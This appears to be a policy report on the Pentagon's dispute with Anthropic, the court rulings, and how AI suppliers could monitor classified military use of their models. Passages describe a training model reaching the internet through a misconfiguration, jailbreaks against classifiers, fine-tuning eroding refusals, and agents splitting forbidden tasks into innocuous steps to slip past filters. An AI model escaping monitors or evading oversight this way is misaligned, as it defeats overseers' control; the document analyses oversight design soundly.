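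The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic also objected to surveillance because, it said, AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgment about what the law ought to be, and the Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest here. The suppliers' best answer is that voters have not clearly chosen practices such as bulk data-buying either, since the government has not published its legal reasoning for them.

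A limit is also hard to call a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel the company to supply it, so in February he may have thought Claude was hard to replace. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. The complaint about private vetoes would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on the same limit.

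The Pentagon has a good case against letting a company approve operations as they happen. Its case against limits set in advance is weaker. Officials of an elected government can read such a limit and decide whether to sign, and for two years they bought Claude on those terms.

### Two courts on the same dispute

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Lin ruled on one designation on 27 August. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the other on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the reasoning on both sides.

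| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
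| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 deals with covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards meant to prevent a mistaken designation. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. He had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

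The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation under the broader wording of § 4713 by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that Anthropic's reasons did not matter. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, in keeping with the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

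The difference in wording explains why the two courts could disagree about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about speech. Judge Lin relied on Michael's memo, in which he traced the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, and noted that officials had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy. Michael kept negotiating after the designation and emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin took the email as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext, since a buyer does not usually try to sign a contract with a company it suspects of sabotage.

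What Anthropic can do to a model after delivery mattered more in the California case than in the Washington one. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it could do neither and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence, and Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future model. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and controls when it enters service.

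As the National Law Review describes it, the Washington majority's reasoning does not depend on a hidden off switch, because training happens before delivery. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the label.

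The two accounts of Anthropic's limits are hard to reconcile. In the California account, the limits on surveillance and weapons were contractual and could not be enforced technically. In Washington, the majority treated restrictions built into the model as the source of the risk. Both can be partly true, because Claude Gov also received safety training and may therefore refuse some requests. But a general tendency to refuse is different from a mechanism that detects and stops mass surveillance, and Anthropic had no such mechanism on the Pentagon's networks.

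### Does enforcing a limit now risk exclusion?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers reason to worry, because if a trained refusal counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, the same reasoning could cover a use filter or an update that tightens one. The National Law Review warns that the ruling could even apply to an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, since the law also covers the risk that a supplier will "deny" access. The two remedies that can stop a breach quickly, blocking requests and suspending service, are also the easiest to describe in the statute's terms.

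Exclusion affects more than the supplier's own contracts, because contractors may not use an excluded product on covered federal contracts. An integrator therefore has to remove the model from what it sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated in the California case that the combined measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment, and its lawyers would probably advise it not to challenge a doubtful breach.

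Anthropic lost its place because it refused to remove two limits from a new agreement, and the court upheld the government's response to that refusal. No breach had been established, so Anthropic was not being punished for enforcing a limit against one. In contrast, a supplier that uses a remedy the Pentagon has already signed could argue that the government accepted the function and cannot now call it a threat. Neither court had to decide that argument, and it might fail because the majority's definition of manipulation does not obviously make an exception for consent.

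The law also permits exclusion without requiring it. Hegseth had to determine that the risk was significant, that removing Claude was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. These conditions may not restrain a determined secretary much, since the majority accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude. The Pentagon has nevertheless kept OpenAI, which claims full control of its own safety stack. This may be because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", or because it has better relations with officials, which a supplier cannot plan on.

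A supplier takes less legal risk by objecting in words than by imposing a technical block. The D.C. Circuit found that the government had not punished a supplier for criticising it, but did not hold that the government may do so. Judge Lin's order supports a supplier that asks hard questions, though it does not require the Pentagon to keep buying from that supplier.

Both rulings could still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's decision, and that its earlier appeal against her preliminary order was on hold awaiting the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed full-court rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises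 no legal question of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have to show that a safeguard was deceptive or subversive before treating it as manipulation. That would be hard to show for a limit the supplier had published and written into its contract.

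## Monitoring use inside a classified network

However the courts rule, a supplier has to learn of a breach before it can object, block the use or withdraw its model. What it can learn depends mainly on who runs the computers that hold the model and who may read the logs. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check that the Pentagon respects its limits. Google employees have warned that their company, under a different arrangement, could not check anything.

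### Four ways to deploy a model

A supplier can monitor a model most closely when it runs in the supplier's own cloud, as it does for ordinary customers. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training runs suggests what is possible there. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes first detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and other AI systems can read the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

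The system is fast, but it is built to catch models that depart from what their developers intended. An analyst who orders a forbidden search is a harder problem, because the model is doing what its user asked. Secret data is also not allowed in a supplier's ordinary cloud, so for classified work the system is useful only as a comparison.

In a government cloud, the supplier's cleared staff can run the safeguards. They have to bring each new filter across the air gap, and may need security approval before they install it. Staff at the supplier's head office learn only what these employees are allowed to pass on.

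On an integrator's platform, the integrator can log the traffic through its own software and choose which approved model responds. The supplier sees what the integrator agrees to share, and on a classified network the integrator needs the government's permission to share anything.

The supplier sees least of how its model is used when it delivers a copy to an air-gapped network and has no staff working inside it. Its only influence then is what it trained into the model before delivery.

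The table gives the usual position in each case, though a contract can change it.

| Arrangement | Request logs | Filter updates | Model version | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Supplier holds them | Supplier makes them at will | Supplier chooses it | Supplier |
| Government cloud with supplier's cleared staff | Cleared staff, as far as their access goes | Cleared staff, after bringing the update in | Cleared staff can check it, given system access | Cleared staff, if the contract allows it |
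| Integrator's platform | Integrator and operator | Integrator installs what the supplier sends | Integrator chooses among approved versions | Integrator; the supplier has to ask |
| Copy on an air-gapped network | Operator only | None, unless the operator installs them | Fixed at delivery; supplier cannot check later changes | Operator, apart from refusals trained in earlier |

Real deployments mix these arrangements. The Pentagon got Claude through integrators, but as a copy that Anthropic could not access, so the company had the blind spots of both arrangements. In April 2026, it told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed Claude model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government never rebutted similar evidence in California.

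A company clearance did not help either. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### OpenAI's claim and the Google letter

When OpenAI says it can "independently verify" its limits, it is describing a government cloud where the supplier's people run and update the filters.

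Putting the model in a classified data centre does not by itself let the company see any requests. Its cleared staff would need to be able to read requests and answers on every part of the network where the model runs, and to change a filter without waiting for the operator's consent. They would also need some assurance that the logs are complete. OpenAI has published none of these details, so its claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

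Amodei was much harsher, calling the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival within hours of the Pentagon's break with his own company, so his verdict does not count for much without evidence. OpenAI said that other AI companies had reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The California record largely supports this for Anthropic, whose limits on surveillance and weapons were purely contractual.

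In April 2026, while Google was negotiating its classified agreement, more than 580 of its employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind. They were concerned about Google handing over a copy of its AI, and wrote that unless Google refused, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Next Web explained that when the AI runs on an air-gapped network, Google cannot see the queries, the answers or the decisions people make with them.

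Anthropic's evidence about Claude supports the letter on this point. The letter is less accurate about classified work in general, because a supplier with cleared staff inside the network could see some uses and perhaps stop them. "The power to stop them" also needs qualifying, because a model can still refuse a request on a network its developer cannot reach if the developer trained it to refuse before delivery.

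The employees also made an argument that does not depend on the air gap. According to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, they called Google's proposed limits technically unenforceable because Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Cleared staff would not solve this problem, because they might see a breach and have no right to intervene. Google's reported terms suggest that the employees were right to worry, since they deny Google a veto over lawful decisions and require it to help adjust filters on request.

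### How Anthropic learned about the Maduro raid

A supplier without logs has to rely on what people tell it. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval because there had been gunfire and "people were shot". Anthropic denied the account, saying that its routine talks with partners covered "strictly technical matters".

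The court record contains a third version. In a March declaration, Under Secretary Michael stated that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about an operation. Judge Lin's order does not name the vendor or the operation, though the details fit Palantir and the raid. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. If the concern was whether Claude could do the task, Anthropic might fairly have called it technical, and the accounts would conflict less than they appear to. None of the three accounts explains why Anthropic thought Claude might have been involved.

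Someone inside the network could probably have found out much faster. During the operation, Palantir's software may have logged which accounts sent requests to Claude, and Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt. But Anthropic could see neither, and the order does not identify anyone who was reading the scores.

### Can a cloud-only model power an autonomous weapon?

OpenAI's argument that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device is partly sound. A drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, and a weapon that must react in a fraction of a second cannot wait for a large language model to generate an answer.

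But a system can choose a target minutes or hours before the shot. Suppose a language model in a data centre receives pictures of 300 vehicles, ranks them by how likely they are to be missile launchers, and sends the coordinates of the top ten to software that dispatches drones. A small vision program on each drone, made by another company, does the steering. If nobody reviews the ten, the combined system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That makes it an autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines the term, even though the language model never leaves the data centre.

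The military has already used models on classified networks to analyse targets in Iran, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Large models therefore have a role in targeting even when they are kept off the weapons themselves, though the report does not show that anyone let a model pick a target without review.

OpenAI relies on its contract as well as its architecture. The contract restricts using the system to direct autonomous weapons, a clause that would be unnecessary if a remote model could not direct one. OpenAI's principles of July 2026, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), state the limit more broadly, as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". A model that picks targets for unsupervised drones would breach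 that wording even if it ran on remote servers.

Cleared staff could check whether each request came from a person's account or from another program, and where the answer went. An answer that goes straight to the software that dispatches drones deserves a closer look than one that appears on an analyst's screen. The model's logs may not show what happens beyond the integrator's software, so the staff would need the integrator's records too.

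### How a use filter works

A use filter runs beside the model and scores each request by how closely it resembles forbidden use. Engineers usually train the filter on examples of forbidden and permitted requests, then choose a score at or above which the system blocks or flags a request. Lowering this threshold catches more breaches but raises more false alarms. Some filters also score the model's answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question produces a dangerous reply.

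Good examples for training a filter on military use are hard to get. Real requests are secret, so a supplier's uncleared engineers have to invent examples, and they may not guess the abbreviations and code names that analysts use. Cleared staff could improve the filter with real requests if the operator allows it.

Even a well-trained filter has little information for judging a request when it processes one at a time. An officer might ask "Which of these phones stayed overnight within 500 metres of this address?" to find a kidnapped soldier or to identify the organisers of a protest. The two uses differ in the order that led to the request and in what the officer does with the answer, and the filter may have access to neither. Requests for help with a chemical weapon are easier to recognise because the content itself is dangerous.

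AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, make monitoring both harder and easier. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who signed the April letter, told Bloomberg that agents particularly worried her because of how independently they can act. An agent might split a forbidden search into 50 steps that each look harmless. But its transcript keeps those steps together, often with the instruction that started them, so a monitor that processes the whole transcript is more likely to identify the purpose. On an integrator's platform, that instruction may stay in the integrator's software while the model receives only the steps.

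A filter can also miss a breach that several people commit together, because no single transcript contains it. To catch that, a monitor has to add up searches across accounts, for example by counting how many phones in one city a unit has looked up in a month. But compartments may keep separate logs, and then only someone with access to all of them can do the count.

Published results for filters are encouraging, but they mostly come from easier problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, mainly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a later version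 refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers have still gotten around safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's announcement of its Pentagon agreement gives no accuracy figures for its filters. A filter for domestic surveillance would probably do worse than Anthropic's because permitted and forbidden searches look so alike.

### A million requests a day

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a classified network handles 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which are breaches. A filter catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. A reviewer can examine 60 flags a day.

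- Correct flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Reviewers: 1,009 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.8, so 17 people

A million requests is plausible for a large network. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, has 1.7 million active users, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Classified networks have fewer users, but one agent can send dozens of requests for a single task.

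Fewer than one flag in 100 is a real breach, so on most days a reviewer who works carefully all day will find none. One breach a day goes unflagged. The system needs 17 reviewers every day, so if the network runs all week and each person works five days, the team needs 24 people before anyone takes leave. All of them need clearances and access to whatever the flagged requests contain, and how far anyone can trust their findings depends partly on who employs them.

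A reviewer who checks sixty flagged requests in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That is enough time to dismiss a request about spare parts, but not to find out why an officer asked which phones were near an address. If there are about 1,000 flags a day and one in ten takes an extra hour of calling the unit and reading its orders, that adds about 100 hours of work a day, or 13 more people.

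Staffing depends much more on false alarms than on missed breaches. Catching all ten breaches would add one flag a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would reduce the number of reviewers needed by eight. If a surveillance filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests, the rate at which Anthropic's newer filter refused them, nine reviewers would be enough, but at 0.38% the network would need 64.

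A second, slower AI model could check the flags before people do, much as OpenAI's reviewer models check the output of its probes. If that model discarded 90% of the false flags and wrongly discarded 10% of the true ones, about 108 flags would remain, which two people could review, but roughly one more breach a day would be missed. Random checks could not replace this process, because a team that read 1,000 randomly chosen requests each day would find a breach only about once every 100 days.

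These figures also matter when deciding whether a filter should block requests or only flag them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, Judge Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the invented rates, a blocking filter would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day to prevent nine breaches, and some of those requests might come from units under fire. A filter that only flags requests would let the legitimate ones through, but it would also let all ten breaches happen.

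The parties could treat urgent and routine work differently. A bulk search of records about Americans can usually wait an hour for a reviewer, so the filter could hold it. The filter could let a combat unit's request through and flag it for review afterwards. A surveillance programme would have little excuse for using the combat route, and a reviewer could check which route each account used.

### Training on classified data

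Anyone who relies on a model's safety tests assumes that the operator is still using the version that passed them. This was reasonable for Claude, since a deployed copy stays the same until a new model replaces it. It can still use secret documents because the analyst's software includes them in each request, but it does not retain them or change afterwards.

The Pentagon has been discussing a plan to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would use a copy of the model in an accredited data centre, according to The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. The model would then learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

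Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, including its refusals. If in every new example an analyst asks for an assessment of a person or place and receives one, the model may learn to answer requests it used to decline, even though nobody meant to remove a safeguard. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi found in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's refusals even when the new data was harmless. They used older models and public data, so their results show that the risk is real but not how large it would be here.

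The filters could also work less well, because a model that has learned code names and unit jargon may use them in its answers, and a filter trained on ordinary English may not recognise what they refer to. Engineers would have to retrain the filter on similar material inside the same data centre.

Secrecy would make the damage harder to find. A model trained on secret reports might repeat them, so officials would almost certainly classify the model itself, and the supplier's uncleared safety researchers could no longer test it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated new versions of Claude without Anthropic's supervision, comparing its answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human responses. Tests like these can measure how well a model does its job without checking whether it still refuses forbidden work. The Pentagon's plan to try the training on commercial satellite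 images first also concerns performance.

The disputed "minimal refusal rates" document obtained by The Intercept suggests that the operator may not mind if the model refuses fewer requests. A customer who wants a more compliant model has little reason to check whether training has made it too compliant.

The supplier could ask cleared staff to run a fixed set of test requests, some forbidden and some permitted, before and after each round of training. If the model refused 190 of 200 forbidden requests before training and 140 afterwards, the contract could bar the new version from service until engineers had restored the lost refusals. No one could learn anything about the secret data from the two totals, so the staff could reasonably ask to send them to the supplier's head office, though a government official would have to approve the release.

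## Cleared staff as checkers of their own workplace

A filter can flag a search of phone records, but someone with a security clearance still has to find out what the search was for and decide whether to object. On the Pentagon's networks, that person might be an engineer from the supplier, a lawyer in the unit or an official who works on responsible AI. Each would be checking an organisation they work for or depend on.

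### Who could do the checking

OpenAI has promised to provide the Pentagon with cleared forward-deployed engineers, employees who work at the customer's site and adapt the product to the customer's job. Safety researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend, support these engineers. OpenAI cites both groups as "additional assurance" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but does not say who can withdraw their access or whom they may tell about a breach. The table therefore shows what usually applies to classified work rather than the terms of any particular AI agreement.

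| Checker | Employer | Who controls their access | What they are likely to see | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-deployed engineers | Supplier | Supplier sponsors the clearance; government grants and can withdraw it; operator decides need-to-know | Faults, settings, logs, perhaps requests | Cleared people with a need-to-know, in the company or the government |
| Safety researchers | Supplier | As for the engineers | Flagged requests, test results | As for the engineers |
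| Lawyers and compliance officers | Operator or its parent agency | Their own agency | Orders, legal opinions, stated purposes; logs if they ask | Commanders, senior lawyers, inspectors general |
| Responsible-AI staff | Pentagon | Pentagon; each service or agency for its own projects | Policies, test plans, what project teams tell them | Their superiors, officials in other parts of the department |

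The engineers and the lawyers tend to see different parts of the evidence. An engineer may see that someone asked which of 40,000 phones were at a demonstration, but not the order that prompted the question. A lawyer can read the order but may never open the model's logs, and has little reason to if the order looks lawful. Someone has to combine the two to establish a breach, and no AI company has published a term that requires engineers and lawyers to share what they have seen with each other.

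Responsible-AI staff are further from users' requests. The Pentagon's central AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. A member of the central staff could know that a project has a monitoring plan without seeing what its users type.

### Losing access without losing a clearance

When the government revokes a contractor employee's clearance, it ordinarily has to give written reasons, and the employee can ask for a hearing. The employee may be unlikely to win, since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, but the dispute leaves a written record.

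An operator can usually keep a checker away from something without revoking her clearance. Suppose an engineer asks twice why a unit has loaded a file of American phone records. The unit moves the work into a compartment and, citing need-to-know, leaves her off the access list. She keeps her clearance, and her badge still opens the door. But flags stop appearing on her screen, and she can't tell whether the searches have stopped too. If OpenAI were her employer, it could still truthfully say that it had cleared staff in the loop.

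Suppose instead that she keeps her access and finds a breach. Her manager may lack the clearance or the need-to-know to hear about it. A company approved for classified work must have at least one senior manager and a security officer with clearances, so she can usually go to one of them. But if the breach is in a compartment, the cleared manager may not be on its access list either. The executives who must decide whether to suspend the service or terminate the contract might be told that there is a problem but not what it is.

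OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and military officials. The group might be a good place to discuss general rules for AI, but an engineer could not describe a secret search there unless everyone in the room had the necessary access.

### Two jobs at once

A supplier sends engineers to make the system work, and their managers will judge them partly on whether the users are happy and whether the Pentagon renews the contract. An engineer who holds up an officer's search may later need that officer's help to install an update. These pressures can affect how even an honest engineer treats a doubtful request.

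Safety researchers have less of this conflict, at least in their formal role. But OpenAI also expects them to "help improve systems over time", and users will usually think, sometimes correctly, that a filter has improved when it blocks less of their work.

The Pentagon gave its Responsible AI Division a job with the same conflict. Officials quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said the division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. It was also supposed to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers".

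There is a decent argument for combining these tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He is right about a target-recognition system that mistakes school buses for missile launchers, which is both irresponsible and ineffective. But a system can also be effective at a forbidden use. A tester would find no fault to fix in a model that accurately identifies the organisers of a protest from their phone records, even if that use is forbidden.

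In January 2026 the Pentagon also changed the definition of responsible AI that the division's staff are supposed to uphold. Under Hegseth's AI strategy, according to GAO, it means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. An official in the division who tried to enforce a supplier's limit would therefore be working against that definition. The division's parent office had already moved down a level in August 2025, when its chief stopped reporting to the deputy secretary of defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's side in the dispute over Anthropic's limits.

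Checkers' judgement may also be affected by loyalty to their colleagues, which is harder to show on an organisation chart. People who spend a year together in a secure room cannot discuss their work at home, so their colleagues become the only people who understand it. They also read the same reports about what an enemy is planning. A checker in this position may see a search that would alarm a stranger as something a good colleague did under pressure. Nobody has published a study of people who check military AI, so how strongly this affects them is unknown.

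### What the NSA's own checkers found

The same closeness helps checkers notice things that an outsider or a filter would miss. The best public evidence of both effects is an internal NSA memo dated 3 May 2012 (NSA, 2012). The compliance office of the agency's Signals Intelligence Directorate, which intercepts communications, sent it to the directorate's head, who was in charge of the work the office checked.

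Compliance staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) counted 2,776 incidents in the year to March 2012, with quarterly totals of 546, 588, 777 and 865. An incident was any case in which staff or systems broke the rules on collecting, keeping, opening or passing on communications. In the last quarter, 586 of the 865 incidents were "roamers", cases in which a legitimate foreign target's phone became active in the United States. The compliance office considered these largely unpreventable. Automated alerts found 64% of that quarter's incidents.

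Improper database searches are a closer parallel to forbidden requests to an AI model. The NSA recorded 115 of them in the same quarter and attributed all but one to operator error, most often an overly broad search. Software was good at detecting phones in the wrong country, but the agency relied mainly on people to find improper searches, and human auditors found 70 of the 115.

The full text of the memo, in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA report on privacy violations* (2013), includes a case that shows how well an insider can check their own workplace. In March 2012 a senior linguist was preparing a target's phone numbers or other identifiers for a move to a new system. The linguist noticed that four were still active, although the target's file had recorded five months earlier that he had a US green card, and so had the legal protections of a "U.S. person". The linguist stopped the collection that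 day and later asked for 881 intercepts to be deleted.

But another analyst had learned about the green card from the Department of Homeland Security in September 2011, and the collection had continued. The agency had also issued 32 reports that contained the man's name. Staff asked for retroactive permission to distribute them, and another branch of the same directorate granted it in two days.

The count of 2,776 covered only NSA's headquarters and other sites in the Washington area, and three officials said it would be substantially higher if it included the agency's other sites, according to the newspaper story reprinted in Daily Herald's *Audit*. It counted incidents, not people or files. In one incident, the agency had kept about 3,032 files of phone records past a five-year limit.

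The compliance office's list of causes, which ranged from typing errors to software limits, also had no entry for deliberate misuse. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems.

The compliance office also did not assess whether the programmes themselves were legal. It counted the old phone records as a breach because someone had kept them too long. In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of those records. An internal checker who only compares each use with the agency's instructions will not discover that the instructions themselves break the law.

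The memo may also show checkers adopting their colleagues' point of view. The checkers attributed the last quarter's rise of 88 incidents to an increase in roamers, and suggested that Chinese targets had been travelling for the Lunar New Year. emptywheel's *The Biggest Math Organization in the World Has a Simple Arithmetic Problem* argues that this holiday explanation hid human error. The NSA's figures support the criticism, since bad database searches rose by 40 and a change in how the agency counted another kind of incident added 20. The explanation could have been a careless mistake, but it was convenient for the directorate.

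Overseers also received less information than the NSA had. For a quarter in which it counted 865 violations, the agency described only 163 in depth to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, according to emptywheel's *The NSA's Funny Numbers, Again*, though redactions make the comparison uncertain. Staff had instructions to replace details with more generic language in reports to the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence. In 2008, a programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and the agency intercepted a "large number" of calls from the capital. It decided it did not need to report this, according to the article quoted in Hot Air's *Audit found NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year* (2013).

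The reports to the board passed through the head of the agency. In NSA's *Report to the Presidents Intelligence Oversight Board 4Q FY 2012* (2013), the inspector general and the general counsel sign first, and the director then concurs and makes it "our combined report". A director reading such a report isn't sinister, but the board received one agreed account from all three, and the inspector general and general counsel were also responsible for training and advising the people they inspected.

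Two months before the memo became public, Deputy Attorney General James Cole had told Congress that "every now and then, there may be a mistake". The public learned the count in August 2013 because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave the memo to The Washington Post. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not receive a copy until the newspaper asked her staff about it.

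In 2014 Congress gave the president, with the Senate's consent, the power to appoint the NSA's inspector general, whom the agency's director had previously chosen. That December, during a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the agency publicly released redacted versions of its reports to the oversight board. Its insiders had found thousands of errors and corrected many of them, but Congress and the public learned the number from others.

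### Three posts out of ten

The NSA at least had a large compliance office with auditors and quarterly figures. The Pentagon's responsible-AI effort is much less substantial, as GAO found when it asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, while the rest said someone would. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

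GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before OpenAI's classified agreement existed, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Monitoring may still be planned where an official answered "don't know", and a "yes" shows only that it was planned, not that it took place. GAO also warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system is unlikely to catch its misuse.

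Seven of the ten posts in the Responsible AI Division were empty, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during a restructuring. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from different components compare problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. During the gap, four components ran into difficulties that they thought more collaboration could have eased. A checker can also use such a council to find out whether something odd in one unit is normal elsewhere. GAO noted that the council still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet.

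The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write the charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. It may struggle to plan the staffing, because GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that it did not know who belonged to its AI workforce.

### Three checkers and one superior

Filling the seven empty posts would help with workload and expertise, but it would not make the division independent. Suppose three people check the same unit, and each has a 50% chance of catching a given breach and reporting it to someone outside the unit who can act on it. One such report is enough for the check to succeed. If the three work independently, all of them fail only one time in eight.

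Now suppose that all three report to the same superior, who can suppress every report and does so in 60% of cases.

- Independent checkers: 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5%
- Three checkers, one superior: 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35, or 35%
- Ten checkers, one superior: (1 − 0.5¹⁰) × 0.4 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

Hiring seven more people raises the chance of success by only five percentage points. No number of checkers could raise it above 40%, because the superior lets reports through only 40% of the time.

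Moving one of the original three out from under the superior helps far more. The two still under the superior succeed 30% of the time (0.75 × 0.4), and the third succeeds half the time whatever the superior does. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5), or 65%, with no added staff.

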